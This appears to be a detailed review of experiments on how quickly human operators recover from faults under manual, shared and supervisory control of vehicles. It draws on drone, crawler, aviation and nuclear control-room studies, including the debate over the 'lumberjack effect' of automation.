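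The tracks suddenly lost part of their grip during a left turn at the end of the route. The screen displayed no alert, so the student had to recognise the slip from how the vehicle moved. Wang did not warn the students that this would happen during the test, but each had practised recovering from a slip in training.

| Result | Manual | Haptic shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the path between ditches | 0.451 m | 0.352 m | 0.217 m |
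| Ditches hit | 14.6% | 25.7% | 18.8% |
| Collisions with no reaction | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Collisions after reacting too late | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Collisions after reacting in time but steering badly | 19 | 27 | 25 |

The distances are root mean square values, which give extra weight to large errors. All the differences between them were significant. Between ditches, supervisory control roughly halved the tracking error. It also left students more attention for the second task, where they gave 89.9% correct answers, compared with 84.2% under manual control. Supervisory control usually has these benefits when everything goes to plan.

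The differences in the share of ditches hit were not statistically significant. Each arrangement involved 144 encounters (twelve students with twelve ditches each), of which 21 ended in a collision under manual control and 27 under supervisory control. Supervisors reacted to every ditch, and in most of their collisions they had reacted early enough to avoid it.

### A quarter of a second

Supervisors took 1.55 seconds on average to begin steering after a ditch appeared, compared with 1.27 seconds for manual drivers. Unlike the difference in collision rates, this difference was statistically significant. It compares supervisors with manual drivers facing the same kind of event, rather than with supervisors on a quiet stretch of the route.

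Supervisors reacted 0.28 seconds later than manual drivers on average. At 1 metre per second, the crawler covers 28 centimetres in that time. With a seven-second warning, a manual driver with the average reaction time would have 5.73 seconds left and a supervisor 5.45, so the delay uses up 4% of the warning. That is a small loss for a slow vehicle with this much notice, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 2.8 metres in the same time and could easily hit a wall.

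Some delays were also longer than this average. In the collisions that better steering could have prevented, supervisors took 2.13 seconds to react and manual drivers took 1.45. These figures come from a small number of collisions, split unequally between the two groups, but they suggest that supervisors sometimes lost more than a quarter of a second when a collision was still preventable.

Part of the delay may come from how Wang measured it. Wang counted a reaction as starting when the speeds set by the two joysticks differed by more than 0.4 metres per second. A supervisor's joysticks were normally together at full speed, so the supervisor had to move them apart by the full amount. A manual driver who was already turning when the ditch appeared had already moved them partly apart and needed a smaller movement to pass the threshold. Wang thinks the takeover itself was too quick and simple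 to explain the delay, and attributes it to reduced vigilance. The delay is small enough for both the measurement method and reduced vigilance to have contributed.

The students also trained only under manual control. They had practised driving round ditches and recovering from a slip, but not taking over from the computer, which put supervisory control at a disadvantage. But a ditch appeared about every 90 seconds, which kept the students alert and gave them plenty of practice at taking over during the run. Wang expects vigilance to suffer more in real mining, where people would need to intervene much less often.

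### When the tracks lost their grip

Wang found a clearer weakness of supervisory control during the slip, when the vehicle strayed significantly further from the path than it did under manual control. Haptic shared control did not differ significantly from manual control in this respect.

Wang counted only the first slip each student met in the test, because after that they would expect another. This was the right decision, but it left four people in each group. One unusually slow or clumsy student can change the average of four people a lot, so the result does little more than justify a larger experiment.

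Maximum distance from the path also depends on speed, not just recovery time. The supervised crawler was travelling at full speed when it began to slip, so it would go further off course than a slower vehicle even if both drivers reacted equally fast. Still, the result makes sense, because a manual driver notices at once when the vehicle responds wrongly to the joystick, whereas a supervisor has to see the change on the screen.

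Supervisors also worked harder once they had taken over. During the slip, they varied the difference between the two joysticks more than manual drivers did and applied force less evenly. Many pulled the joysticks back much further than necessary. Wang conjectures that suddenly discovering an emergency made them tense. An average workload score for the whole drive could miss this extra effort, because a supervisor may work very hard for only ten seconds in an otherwise easy quarter of an hour.

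### Why shared control hit more ditches

Students hit more ditches with haptic shared control than with either of the other arrangements, even though it is meant to avoid a sudden takeover by never having the driver let go of the controls. The difference was not significant, but it is large enough to need an explanation, and there are two good ones.

The first is how Wang timed the ditches. A ditch appeared when the vehicle was seven seconds away at its current speed, so that fast and slow drivers would get the same warning time. Under supervisory control, the computer's target speed was 1 metre per second, so the ditch appeared 7 metres ahead. Under haptic shared control, the target was only 0.8 metres per second, and students tended to keep to it. At that speed, the ditch appeared 5.6 metres ahead.

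However, the slower vehicle needed just as much room to turn. A driver at 0.8 metres per second who reacts in 1.27 seconds has about 4.6 metres left before the ditch, while a supervisor at full speed who reacts in 1.55 seconds has almost 5.5 metres. A supervisor could therefore react later and still avoid the ditch more easily. This probably explains why, in nine collisions under haptic shared control, the driver reacted too late for even the sharpest turn to help. Manual drivers may also have had slightly less room than the supervisors, because they could not exceed 1 metre per second and slowed one track whenever they turned. The collision rates are therefore a poor basis for ranking the three arrangements.

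The other explanation is that the joysticks pushed the wrong way. Wang calculated the force on each of them as

F = (K + c × e) × (θ − θ*)

where θ is the joystick's angle, θ* is the angle the computer prefers, e is the vehicle's distance from the path, K is the stiffness of an ordinary spring and c is a constant. On a clear path this is helpful, because the joystick becomes stiffer as the vehicle strays. But the computer did not know about the ditches. A student who swerved to avoid one moved away from the path, which increased e, and the joystick resisted harder the further the student got. The guidance became strongest just when it was most wrong.

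Wang did this deliberately to test what happens when guidance is faulty, and suggests that a better system would reduce the force when the operator resists it. The guidance's one advantage around the ditches was that students who avoided a collision got back to the path in a shorter distance than under manual control. Wang considers haptic shared control the most promising of the three for long operations. The slip results and improved tracking give this view some support, but a designer would first have to fix the guidance around obstacles.

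### Seconds and minutes

The Duke and Delft experiments tested different parts of recovery, which may explain why supervisors did at least as well as manual operators at Duke but reacted more slowly at Delft. At Duke, a loud noise signaled the problem, and a supervisor could leave the drone hovering while planning another way out. A delay of a quarter of a second would hardly affect the time for the whole return flight. At Delft, the student had to notice a ditch or a slip, take control of a moving vehicle, and steer it back to the same path, with no new route to plan.

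Together, the two experiments suggest only that supervisors can be slightly slower than manual operators to start steering, and may let a vehicle stray further when it misbehaves without an alarm. Neither experiment found that supervisors take longer to work out a new plan or fail significantly more often. The supervisors at Duke had trained on the interface they used, while those at Delft had trained only as manual drivers, which may explain some of the apparent difference between the experiments.

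The vehicle's behaviour also mattered. The crawler's computer could not recognise a ditch, so it drove towards each one at full speed until the student pulled back a joystick. If the crawler had been able to stop and wait, a supervisor who reacted 0.28 seconds late would have lost only 0.28 seconds.

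## Why might a supervisor be slower to recover?

In the Delft crawler experiment, supervisors began steering about a quarter of a second later than manual drivers. But starting to steer is only a small part of recovering. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and enter the command, and then the vehicle has to carry it out. A computer between the operator and the vehicle tends to lengthen some of these steps but can shorten others.

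### A blocked corridor, step by step

Suppose a drone is flying down a corridor when part of the ceiling collapses in front of it. The drone stops by itself, and it can get around the blockage through a side room. The times below are invented.

| Step | Joysticks | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 s | 5 s |
| Understanding | 4 s | 9 s |
| Choosing | 15 s | 10 s |
| Entering the command | 1 s | 12 s |
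| Carrying it out | 24 s | 14 s |
| Total | 45 s | 50 s |

The joystick operator sees the ceiling fall on the camera picture, but the supervisor is watching a map, sees only that the drone's icon has stopped moving, and has to open the camera view to find out why. The supervisor then makes up a little of the lost time, because the map makes the side room easy to find and nobody has to keep the drone off the walls in the meantime. Placing several waypoints takes longer than pushing a stick, but the computer flies the new route without drifting or overshooting.

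In this example, noticing, understanding and entering take longer with the computer, while choosing and carrying out take less time. Fairly small design changes would reverse the result. If an alarm cut the supervisor's noticing time to two seconds, and a camera picture that opened with the alarm cut understanding time to five, the total would drop to 43 seconds.

Sometimes how quickly the operator notices a problem matters more than the total recovery time. Suppose the drone could not stop by itself and would hit the rubble after three seconds. The joystick operator, who notices after one second, can pull back the stick before knowing what has fallen. The supervisor notices two seconds after the crash. The later steps can usually wait once the vehicle is safe, but the operator often has to notice the problem quickly to make it safe, and one who is busy with another vehicle may be late even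 to look.

### Controllers and monitors

Researchers have studied noticing more closely than the other steps, mostly by comparing people who control a system with people who watch an autopilot control it. *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) describes two well-known experiments. People used a stick to cancel out an error on a screen. Without warning, the system began to respond differently to the stick, and they had to report the change.

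In one experiment, people who were in control reported the change after about a second, while passive monitors took three to five times as long. Another group held a stick and believed they were in control, but were watching a recording of someone else's run. They took only about 50% longer than the real controllers. This group had no more control than the monitors, which suggests that much of the monitors' delay came from being less involved in the task.

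The other experiment points to a different cause. The same people took part under all three arrangements, and the deceived controllers had real control until two seconds before the change. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023) reports that real controllers noticed the change within one second in about 70% of runs. Both the deceived controllers and the monitors took three to five seconds to reach the same percentage. In this experiment, people needed to feel the system respond to their own movements, and believing that they were in control didn't help much.

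In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) looked more closely at where the advantage comes from. Five student pilots either kept a cursor on a moving target with a joystick or watched an autopilot do it. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the autopilot to be about as accurate as each student, so that the students monitoring it were not watching a better performance than their own. Several times in each 150-second run, the joystick went from mainly setting the cursor's speed to mainly setting its acceleration. A drone with this fault would keep drifting after its operator had centred the stick.

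The students noticed the change faster when they were in control. Their average times across conditions were mostly between two and four seconds. Wickens and Kessel describe the controllers as only slightly less accurate than the monitors, on a score that also accounts for false alarms. But with no other task, the students caught only about 48% of the changes when they were controlling and about 69% when they were monitoring. Although they raised slightly fewer false alarms as controllers, they missed many more changes. Only responses within six seconds counted, so if a controller would have needed eight seconds to respond, the change was recorded as a miss and left out of the average time.

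The controllers' early advantage seems to have come from feeling their own hand movements. When the cursor began to respond differently, the students started moving the joystick faster to compensate, which gave them an extra clue for the first second or two. After that, their corrections made the fault harder to see by keeping the cursor closer to the target. Someone who was only monitoring didn't have the early clue from the joystick but could watch the error grow.

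The controllers' advantage was larger when different people did the controlling and the monitoring. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested 18 people in separate groups and found that controllers were faster and more accurate. *The Internal Model*, an earlier report on the same experiment, estimates the gap at roughly five times that of the five-student study, on a score that combines speed and accuracy. The monitors did about as well as those in the five-student study, but the controllers did better, perhaps because they had not also spent time learning to rely on their eyes. Drone operators who switch between joysticks and waypoints are more like the five students, so the smaller advantage is probably the better guide for them.

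### When the monitors did better

Ephrath and Young also describe an experiment with the opposite result. Professional pilots flew landing approaches in a simulated Boeing cockpit, starting 12 miles from the runway. The autopilot handled sideways steering, vertical steering, both, or neither, and the pilots did the rest by hand. In some runs, the guidance slowly led the aircraft off course. A sideways failure produced an error of about 1.25 degrees after 100 seconds, and a vertical failure produced 0.35 degrees after 30 seconds.

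This time, monitors noticed the failures faster than controllers did and missed none. Every failure that a pilot missed was in the direction the pilot was steering by hand.

One explanation is workload, since steering an approach takes a lot of attention and the pilots took longer to notice failures when their workload was higher. But Wickens and Kessel doubted that this was the whole reason. They had given their students a second task, keeping an unstable marker centred with the other hand. It made both controllers and monitors worse at detecting failures, but the controllers were still faster. Wickens and Kessel point instead to the kind of failure. A slow drift off course does not change how the aircraft responds to the controls, so the pilot feels nothing unusual through them.

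The cockpit display probably made this worse. Pilots who flew by hand followed a flight director, a marker on the screen that shows how to tilt the aircraft to stay on course. When the guidance failed, the marker was wrong, so a pilot could follow it perfectly and see no error. A pilot who was monitoring had more time to compare it with the other instruments.

Monitors also did better in a task that didn't involve steering. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987), in *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, gave nine people a decision-making task with the same errors to detect in manual and automatic modes. People were better at telling errors from correct decisions in the automatic mode. In the manual mode, they reported a higher workload and were more reluctant to call something an error.

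Whether a supervisor is slower to recover depends on the fault. Manual control helps an operator notice that a vehicle has begun to respond differently, as when a drone loses a propeller or a crawler's tracks lose their grip. It doesn't help much, and may even hurt, when the vehicle responds normally but is going to the wrong place.

### Faults that an autopilot hides

An autopilot can also make a fault harder to notice by correcting for it. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot met two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one, the left engine lost power over a minute; in the other, ice built up and made the nose rise. The pilots thought they were there to judge how realistic the simulator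 was.

The pilots took 20.8 seconds on average to notice the engine failure when flying by hand and 20.4 seconds when using autopilot. By hand, most noticed it by feeling the aircraft roll and turn, but on autopilot most saw the drop on an engine gauge, probably because they had more time to look at the gauges.

No gauge showed the icing. Pilots took an average of 69.8 seconds to notice it when flying by hand and 77.7 seconds on autopilot, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More worryingly, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice on autopilot only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, as the students had done with the joystick.

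The autopilot in this aircraft moved the control column as it steered, so pilots who kept their hands on the column could feel its corrections. Two of the 13 pilots who did so noticed the ice too late, compared with six of the seven who did not. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more careful ones may have been more likely both to hold the column and to notice the ice in time. But touch is also a plausible explanation, because several pilots did not see that the column had moved all the way forward before the stall.

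These pilots sat in a moving cockpit and could feel the aircraft tilt. A drone supervisor working from a map and a tablet can't feel that motion, and usually has no moving control column either.

### Giving the supervisor the automation's commands

Designers could give some of this information back. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, start from the fact that a controller knows what command they have just given, while a supervisor sees only its result. A simple controller gives a command u in proportion to the distance between the target r and the vehicle's position y:

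u = K × (r − y)

Anyone who knows u, y and the constant K can therefore work out where the controller is trying to go:

r = y + u / K

The command also comes before the movement it causes, so the supervisor gets the information earlier. In a simulation with a realistic reaction delay, using the command reduced the typical error in estimating the target by about 30%.

Gilbert and colleagues then tested ten people. Each watched a cursor and three moving targets on a screen and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. A human operator, standing in for the automation, steered the cursor and occasionally switched targets. Depending on the condition, participants had no access to the operator's commands, could see a joystick that moved with the operator's, or rested a hand on that joystick.

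| Access to the command | Average delay | Time on the correct target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 s | 86.6% |
| Sight | 0.56 s | 84.7% |
| Touch | 0.49 s | 88.3% |

Only the difference in accuracy between touch and sight was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that feeling the command makes a supervisor faster, or that it is better than having no command signal. Participants had also practised with the touch display but not with the visual one, which some ignored or found distracting. The vehicle worked normally throughout, so participants had to work out which target it was following but never had to notice a failure.

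The operator may also mistake the automation's command for the vehicle's condition. A Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed near Jakarta in 2021 after one engine lost thrust while the autopilot was trying to hold a right turn. In van den Eijkel's account of the official investigation, the autopilot steered further right to compensate, but the aircraft slowly rolled left. When an alarm surprised the crew, the position of the controls made them think the aircraft was leaning too far to the right. The pilot steered hard left, rolling the aircraft onto its back, and everyone on board died.

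### Out of the loop

That crew knew something was wrong but not what. In a 1983 paper called *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make it harder to work out what is wrong. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator gets less practice, spends long periods on tiring monitoring, and then has to step in when the computer can't handle the situation. Bainbridge concluded that such operators need more training than manual operators.

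Researchers describe an operator who has lost track of a system in this way as "out of the loop." Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task. Some made the decisions alone, some shared them with an expert system (a program that recommends or makes decisions), and some left them entirely to the system. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

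People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked manually throughout. They had taken in the basic facts about as well but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was probably because people using full automation had received information passively rather than using it to make decisions.

This study does include a comparison with manual work, and its result fits the idea that supervisors lose time understanding a problem as well as noticing it. But the participants were choosing routes rather than rescuing a moving vehicle. The failure also removed the automation altogether, whereas a supervisor whose drone is hovering in front of rubble still has a working autopilot.

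An operator can also lose track of a vehicle because the automation is working well. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The crew noticed and tried to restart it, but left the autopilot on. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept the wings level by steering against the uneven thrust, and the crew did not understand how much it was compensating. When the captain switched it off, he did not correct the roll in time, and the aircraft turned over and fell 30,000 feet before he regained control. US investigators concluded that the autopilot had effectively hidden the approaching loss of control, though they also blamed fatigue and the crew's reliance on the autopilot.

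### Mode confusion

Sometimes an operator understands the emergency but not what the automation is doing or what a command will do. This is called mode confusion. Cummings and Thornburg say in *Paying Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* that it worsened the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. In both cases, operators had to switch quickly from monitoring to emergency action.

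An unmanned Predator B on border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after a similar misunderstanding. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot's console locked up, so he switched control of the aircraft to a second console, which the camera operator had been using. A lever there that had adjusted the camera now controlled the engine, and it was set to cut off the fuel. The checklist required the crew to match the levers on the two consoles before switching, but the pilot did not follow it.

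The engine stopped. The crew saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, so they shut down the radio link on the ground. This should have made the aircraft climb and fly a pre-set course until they regained contact. Without an engine it could not climb, and it crashed.

The crew lost the aircraft mainly because they misunderstood the situation. They noticed the loss of height and responded, but their response was meant for a different problem. Nothing suggests that someone with joysticks would have been safer, since the lever that stopped the engine was itself a direct control. The danger came from a lever whose function changed when the pilot switched consoles. Any interface with more than one mode can have this problem, including a tablet that switches between a map and joysticks on the same screen.

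### Choosing a response

A computer can help a supervisor choose faster by suggesting what to do, provided that the suggestion is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an automated system helped people diagnose faults. The system improved their diagnoses and left them more attention for a second task, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of them followed it. In an emergency, a supervisor who does the same may quickly enter a bad plan and then have to notice and understand a second problem.

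Automation is more likely to make bad suggestions in the situations that call for recovery. Cummings and Thornburg point out that a planning program considers only the variables that its designers thought important and could put into numbers. Checking the automated plan can be worth the time even on an ordinary mission. In a simulated search with five unmanned vehicles, people who could adjust the plan found over 20% more targets than the automation alone.

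People under time pressure take shortcuts with or without a computer's advice. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which airline pilots who were short of time decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the information available. In another study, operators who had to redirect a missile quickly often picked one that was good enough rather than the best. Choosing a good-enough option is sometimes the right approach to recovery. For example, a drone in a damaged building needs a safe way out soon, even if the route is ten metres longer than necessary.

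A supervisor also has to decide whether to keep using the automation. Van den Eijkel reviews experiments by Beringer and Harris (1999) in which pilots flew a simulated aircraft on autopilot and the autopilot developed faults. In one of them, the nose slowly drifted upwards. Pilots who immediately disconnected the autopilot took 17.7 seconds on average to deal with the drift, while those who first overrode the autopilot by hand took 46.2 seconds. Seven pilots said their policy was to leave the autopilot on during mild faults and disconnect it only for severe ones.

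That policy saves trouble when a fault really is mild, but a gradual fault looks mild at first. All the pilots were using the autopilot, so we cannot tell from the times whether manual pilots would have recovered sooner. A manual pilot would at least not have had to decide whether to take over.

### When the commands are too coarse

Once the supervisor knows what to do, the interface may not offer a good way to command it. Commands such as "go to this point" or "inspect this object" save effort because each one covers many small movements, but designers choose them for the jobs they expect. If a drone has a cable caught on one leg, its operator may need to move it 20 centimetres backwards, look, and then turn it slightly. Tapping a map of the whole building is a poor way to do that. The supervisory interface from the Graz experiment would have been no better, because it let people send a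 drone round a room or through an opening but not steer it.

The supervisor can try to build the movement out of several waypoints, each with its own position and altitude. This takes time, and the supervisor has to guess how the computer will fly between them. For every correction, the supervisor has to edit the plan and send it again, whereas someone with a joystick can correct the movement while it is happening.

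Opening the joysticks solves this problem but requires a handover to manual control. On the Duke drone, it also replaces the map with the camera picture, so the operator gains fine control but can no longer see the other ways out. Joysticks help much less over a slow radio link, where the operator has to move a little and wait. Over such a link, a short list of small movements that the drone can complete on its own, such as backing up half a metre, might be more precise than waypoints and quicker than steering.

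### Time to think

An emergency also adds to the work of a manual operator, who was already busy, so joysticks may not be safer in an emergency. With the ceiling down and dust on the camera, the operator still has to keep the drone away from the walls while working out what happened and looking for another route. The pilots in the landing experiment missed failures only where they were steering by hand, and their emergency was mild.

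A supervisor whose vehicle can hold its position safely does not have to do everything at once. Taking ten seconds to study the map may save much more time by avoiding a second dead end. This is probably the best argument for supervisory control in an emergency, but it doesn't apply to every vehicle. An ordinary fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, although it can often circle. A drone that has lost track of its position may drift into a wall while its display shows it hovering safely. Batteries also run down, and as the China Airlines crew found, a vehicle can look stable while its condition gets steadily worse.

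Many small drones can also hold position under manual control, without waypoints. They hover when the operator lets go of the sticks, because the software that keeps them steady is still running. A manual operator with such a drone can notice the falling ceiling at once, let go, and then take as long to think as a supervisor would.

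## Does more automation always make failures harder to handle?

Most of the experiments on noticing faults compared a person who steers with a person who watches an autopilot steer. Designers usually have more options than these two, from automating a little of a task to automating nearly all of it. Many researchers expect a failure to do more harm as more of the task is automated.

### The lumberjack effect

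A tall tree falls harder than a short one, so researchers call this expectation the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, set it out in a 2020 reply to critics. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and as it rises, the hypothesis predicts that:

- routine performance improves;
- workload falls, as long as the automation works;
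- situation awareness gets worse;
- performance after the automation fails gets worse.

The last prediction compares people who face the same failure after working with different amounts of automation, not the same people before and after a failure.

The degree of automation depends on how much the computer does at each stage and how many stages it handles. Suppose a drone's computer marks a blocked corridor on the map. It would have a higher degree of automation if it also suggested a detour, and a higher one still if it flew the detour without the operator's approval. Some designs can't be ranked this way. For example, one computer might analyse all the sensor data but leave every decision to the operator, while another analyses very little but suggests a route.

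### What eighteen experiments found

Wickens and colleagues base the hypothesis on a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier experiments) that Linda Onnasch led in 2014. Her team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They included the 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. In 14 of them, the participants were students.

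Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and treated two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

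where C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. If performance improves at every step up in automation, tau is +1. If it gets worse at every step, tau is −1. The table gives the averages across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
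| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on a second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All of these averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for automation's benefits is stronger than the evidence for its costs. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible when researchers have stated a prediction in advance, but a two-sided test, which could also detect automation helping after a failure, would double the p-values. They would then be about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness, and only the result for routine performance would still be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

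The individual experiments also disagreed. Of the nine that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that it worsened with more automation. Of the eleven that measured situation awareness, five found a decline, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The workload results were just as mixed. Research on cars has not settled the matter either. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found about the same workload in partially automated driving as in manual driving.

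A tau of −0.34 doesn't measure how much worse people did. An experiment in which automation slowed people by half a second counts the same as one in which it slowed them by a minute, provided both differences were significant. The figure also covers only one kind of emergency, in which the automation stopped working altogether and people had to do the task by hand.

### From showing information to choosing actions

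Onnasch's team then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. It was stronger in the six experiments where the less automated system only gathered or analysed information, while the more automated one also recommended or selected an action. In these six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

Their explanation is that people understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it. Similarly, in memory experiments, people remember words they came up with themselves better than words they only read. A drone operator who has picked every route knows which corridors are open and why the last route went through the side room. One who has been accepting the computer's routes may have to work this out after the computer fails.

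This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the figure of −0.90. The team looked for the pattern after seeing the data, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Those two had taus of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. Two experiments from one group are a good reason to run a third, but they do little to establish the pattern.

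The team cautiously advised designers to give people some part in choosing and carrying out actions where manual takeover is a serious concern. They also rejected the common advice to choose a medium level of automation, because they found no level up to which automation could be added without drawbacks.

### A stuck valve in a nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that results from students doing simple tasks would carry over to professionals. They tested the predictions with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

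Eight crews carried out written procedures at four levels of automation. At the lowest level they worked through the steps themselves, and at the other three a computerised procedure system did increasing amounts of the work. The crews began with a half-hour test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. One valve stuck open, and the crews were supposed to close a second valve that blocked the same line. The experimenters then introduced another problem, such as a leak, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both events brought the pressure relief system back into use, so the stuck valve mattered again each time.

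More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at dealing with the fault, or significantly change their workload. Their situation awareness scores went up, contrary to the prediction. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, an earlier set of slides by the same researchers (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), reports that automation explained about 30% of the variation in these scores.

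The same slides include a result that supports the lumberjack effect. Operators said that with more automation they cooperated less well with the system and had more trouble with being out of the loop.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe an experiment on computerised procedures in a French simulator. Automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system.

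In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when something failed. Experts reviewed the recordings for moments when a crew had lost track of what the plant was doing. They flagged 17 probable cases, but closer analysis did not find the expected drop in performance. Every crew had a lot of automation, so the study can't show how they would have done with less.

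### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the stuck-valve experiment. The most important is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working as designed. A good procedure system should help people deal with a stuck valve, and a more capable one might well help more. They argued that to test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters should have made the procedure system itself crash or give wrong instructions.

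This is a good objection to using the experiment as a test of the hypothesis, but it doesn't make the experiment less useful. Many real emergencies begin with an equipment fault or a change in the surroundings while the automation works as designed. A drone supervisor facing a blocked corridor is in a situation more like the crews' than like a total breakdown.

Another objection is to how the experimenters measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various measurements, such as pressures and temperatures, had been, and the experimenters compared these with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. A rating at the end also can't show how long the crew took to understand the problem. The rise in awareness is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it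 first appears. Experiments on nuclear procedures by the engineer Qing Tao found the more usual pattern, in which operators with more automation performed well and had less workload, but their situation awareness fell.

The remaining objections are that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference, that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' complaints about being out of the loop. The last objection seems partly justified. Operators may dislike a system just because it is new to them, but they are also well placed to notice when they have lost track of what is happening.

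Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which greatly increased statistical power, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data largely address the criticism about sample size, but not the one about what failed.

Every scenario also involved a stuck relief valve, so the fault could hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario. Some crews still never found the fix. But an experiment that repeats a fault is better evidence of how automation affects solving a problem than of how it affects noticing one.

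Jamieson and Skraaning went too far in concluding that the lumberjack model has "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". But they showed that its predictions may not hold for trained crews, and Wickens and colleagues themselves accept that the question is open.

### Consent and exception with drones

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared three ways of controlling simulated unmanned aircraft. Twelve people looked for targets with one, two or four aircraft at a time. In two of the conditions, the computer proposed actions and either waited for approval (management by consent) or did not (management by exception). In the third, called manual control, operators did not have this help. One person can't steer four aircraft by joystick at once, so "manual control" probably didn't mean continuous steering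 here.

The computer's advice was always correct for half of the participants and correct 95% of the time for the other half, who were not told this. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two arrangements. The effect of automation on ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice.

The middle arrangement did best overall, which doesn't fit a simple rule that each step up in automation helps in routine work and hurts after a failure. A likely reason is that requiring approval gives the operator a moment to catch bad advice, while under management by exception the automation goes ahead unless the operator intervenes in time. The experiment had only six people at each level of reliability, too few to establish much about how well operators caught the errors.

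Two later drone experiments also found no neat trade-off. In the meta-analysis, a 2009 experiment on routing drones, with six participants, was the only one of 16 in which more automation went with worse routine performance. Cummings and Mitchell argue that too much automation can make operators lose skills and situation awareness, while too little can overload them in routine tasks under time pressure. In their experiment with several drones, operators tended to do worse under management by exception, particularly when they had to change their plans often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Each arrangement had only three participants.

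### The right level for whom?

The US Army developed a program called RoboLeader to help one person manage a team of robots. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, tested how much of the job RoboLeader should take over. Thirty people each guided a simulated convoy through a town three times. The convoy was a drone, an unmanned ground vehicle and the participant's own crewed vehicle. Fires, roadblocks and intelligence reports forced changes of route, and participants also had to watch camera views of their surroundings for armed people and vehicles.

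| Condition | Distance between vehicles | Changes of route |
|---|---|---|
| "Manual" | Participant pauses and restarts vehicles | Participant edits the waypoints |
| "Semi-autonomous" | RoboLeader | Participant edits the waypoints |
| "Fully autonomous" | RoboLeader | RoboLeader proposes; participant approves or edits |

The labels "manual" and "fully autonomous" are misleading. The vehicles followed waypoints even in the "manual" condition, so every condition was a form of supervisory control. In the "fully autonomous" condition, participants still had to approve each new route, which is management by consent.

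On average, more help from RoboLeader improved performance and reduced workload, but there were large differences between people. Wright and colleagues tested participants' spatial ability, for example by asking whether two drawings could show the same cube from different sides. People with low scores did better with each increase in automation, while people with high scores did worse at the highest level than at the one below it. The help also raised low scorers' situation awareness nearly to the level of high scorers.

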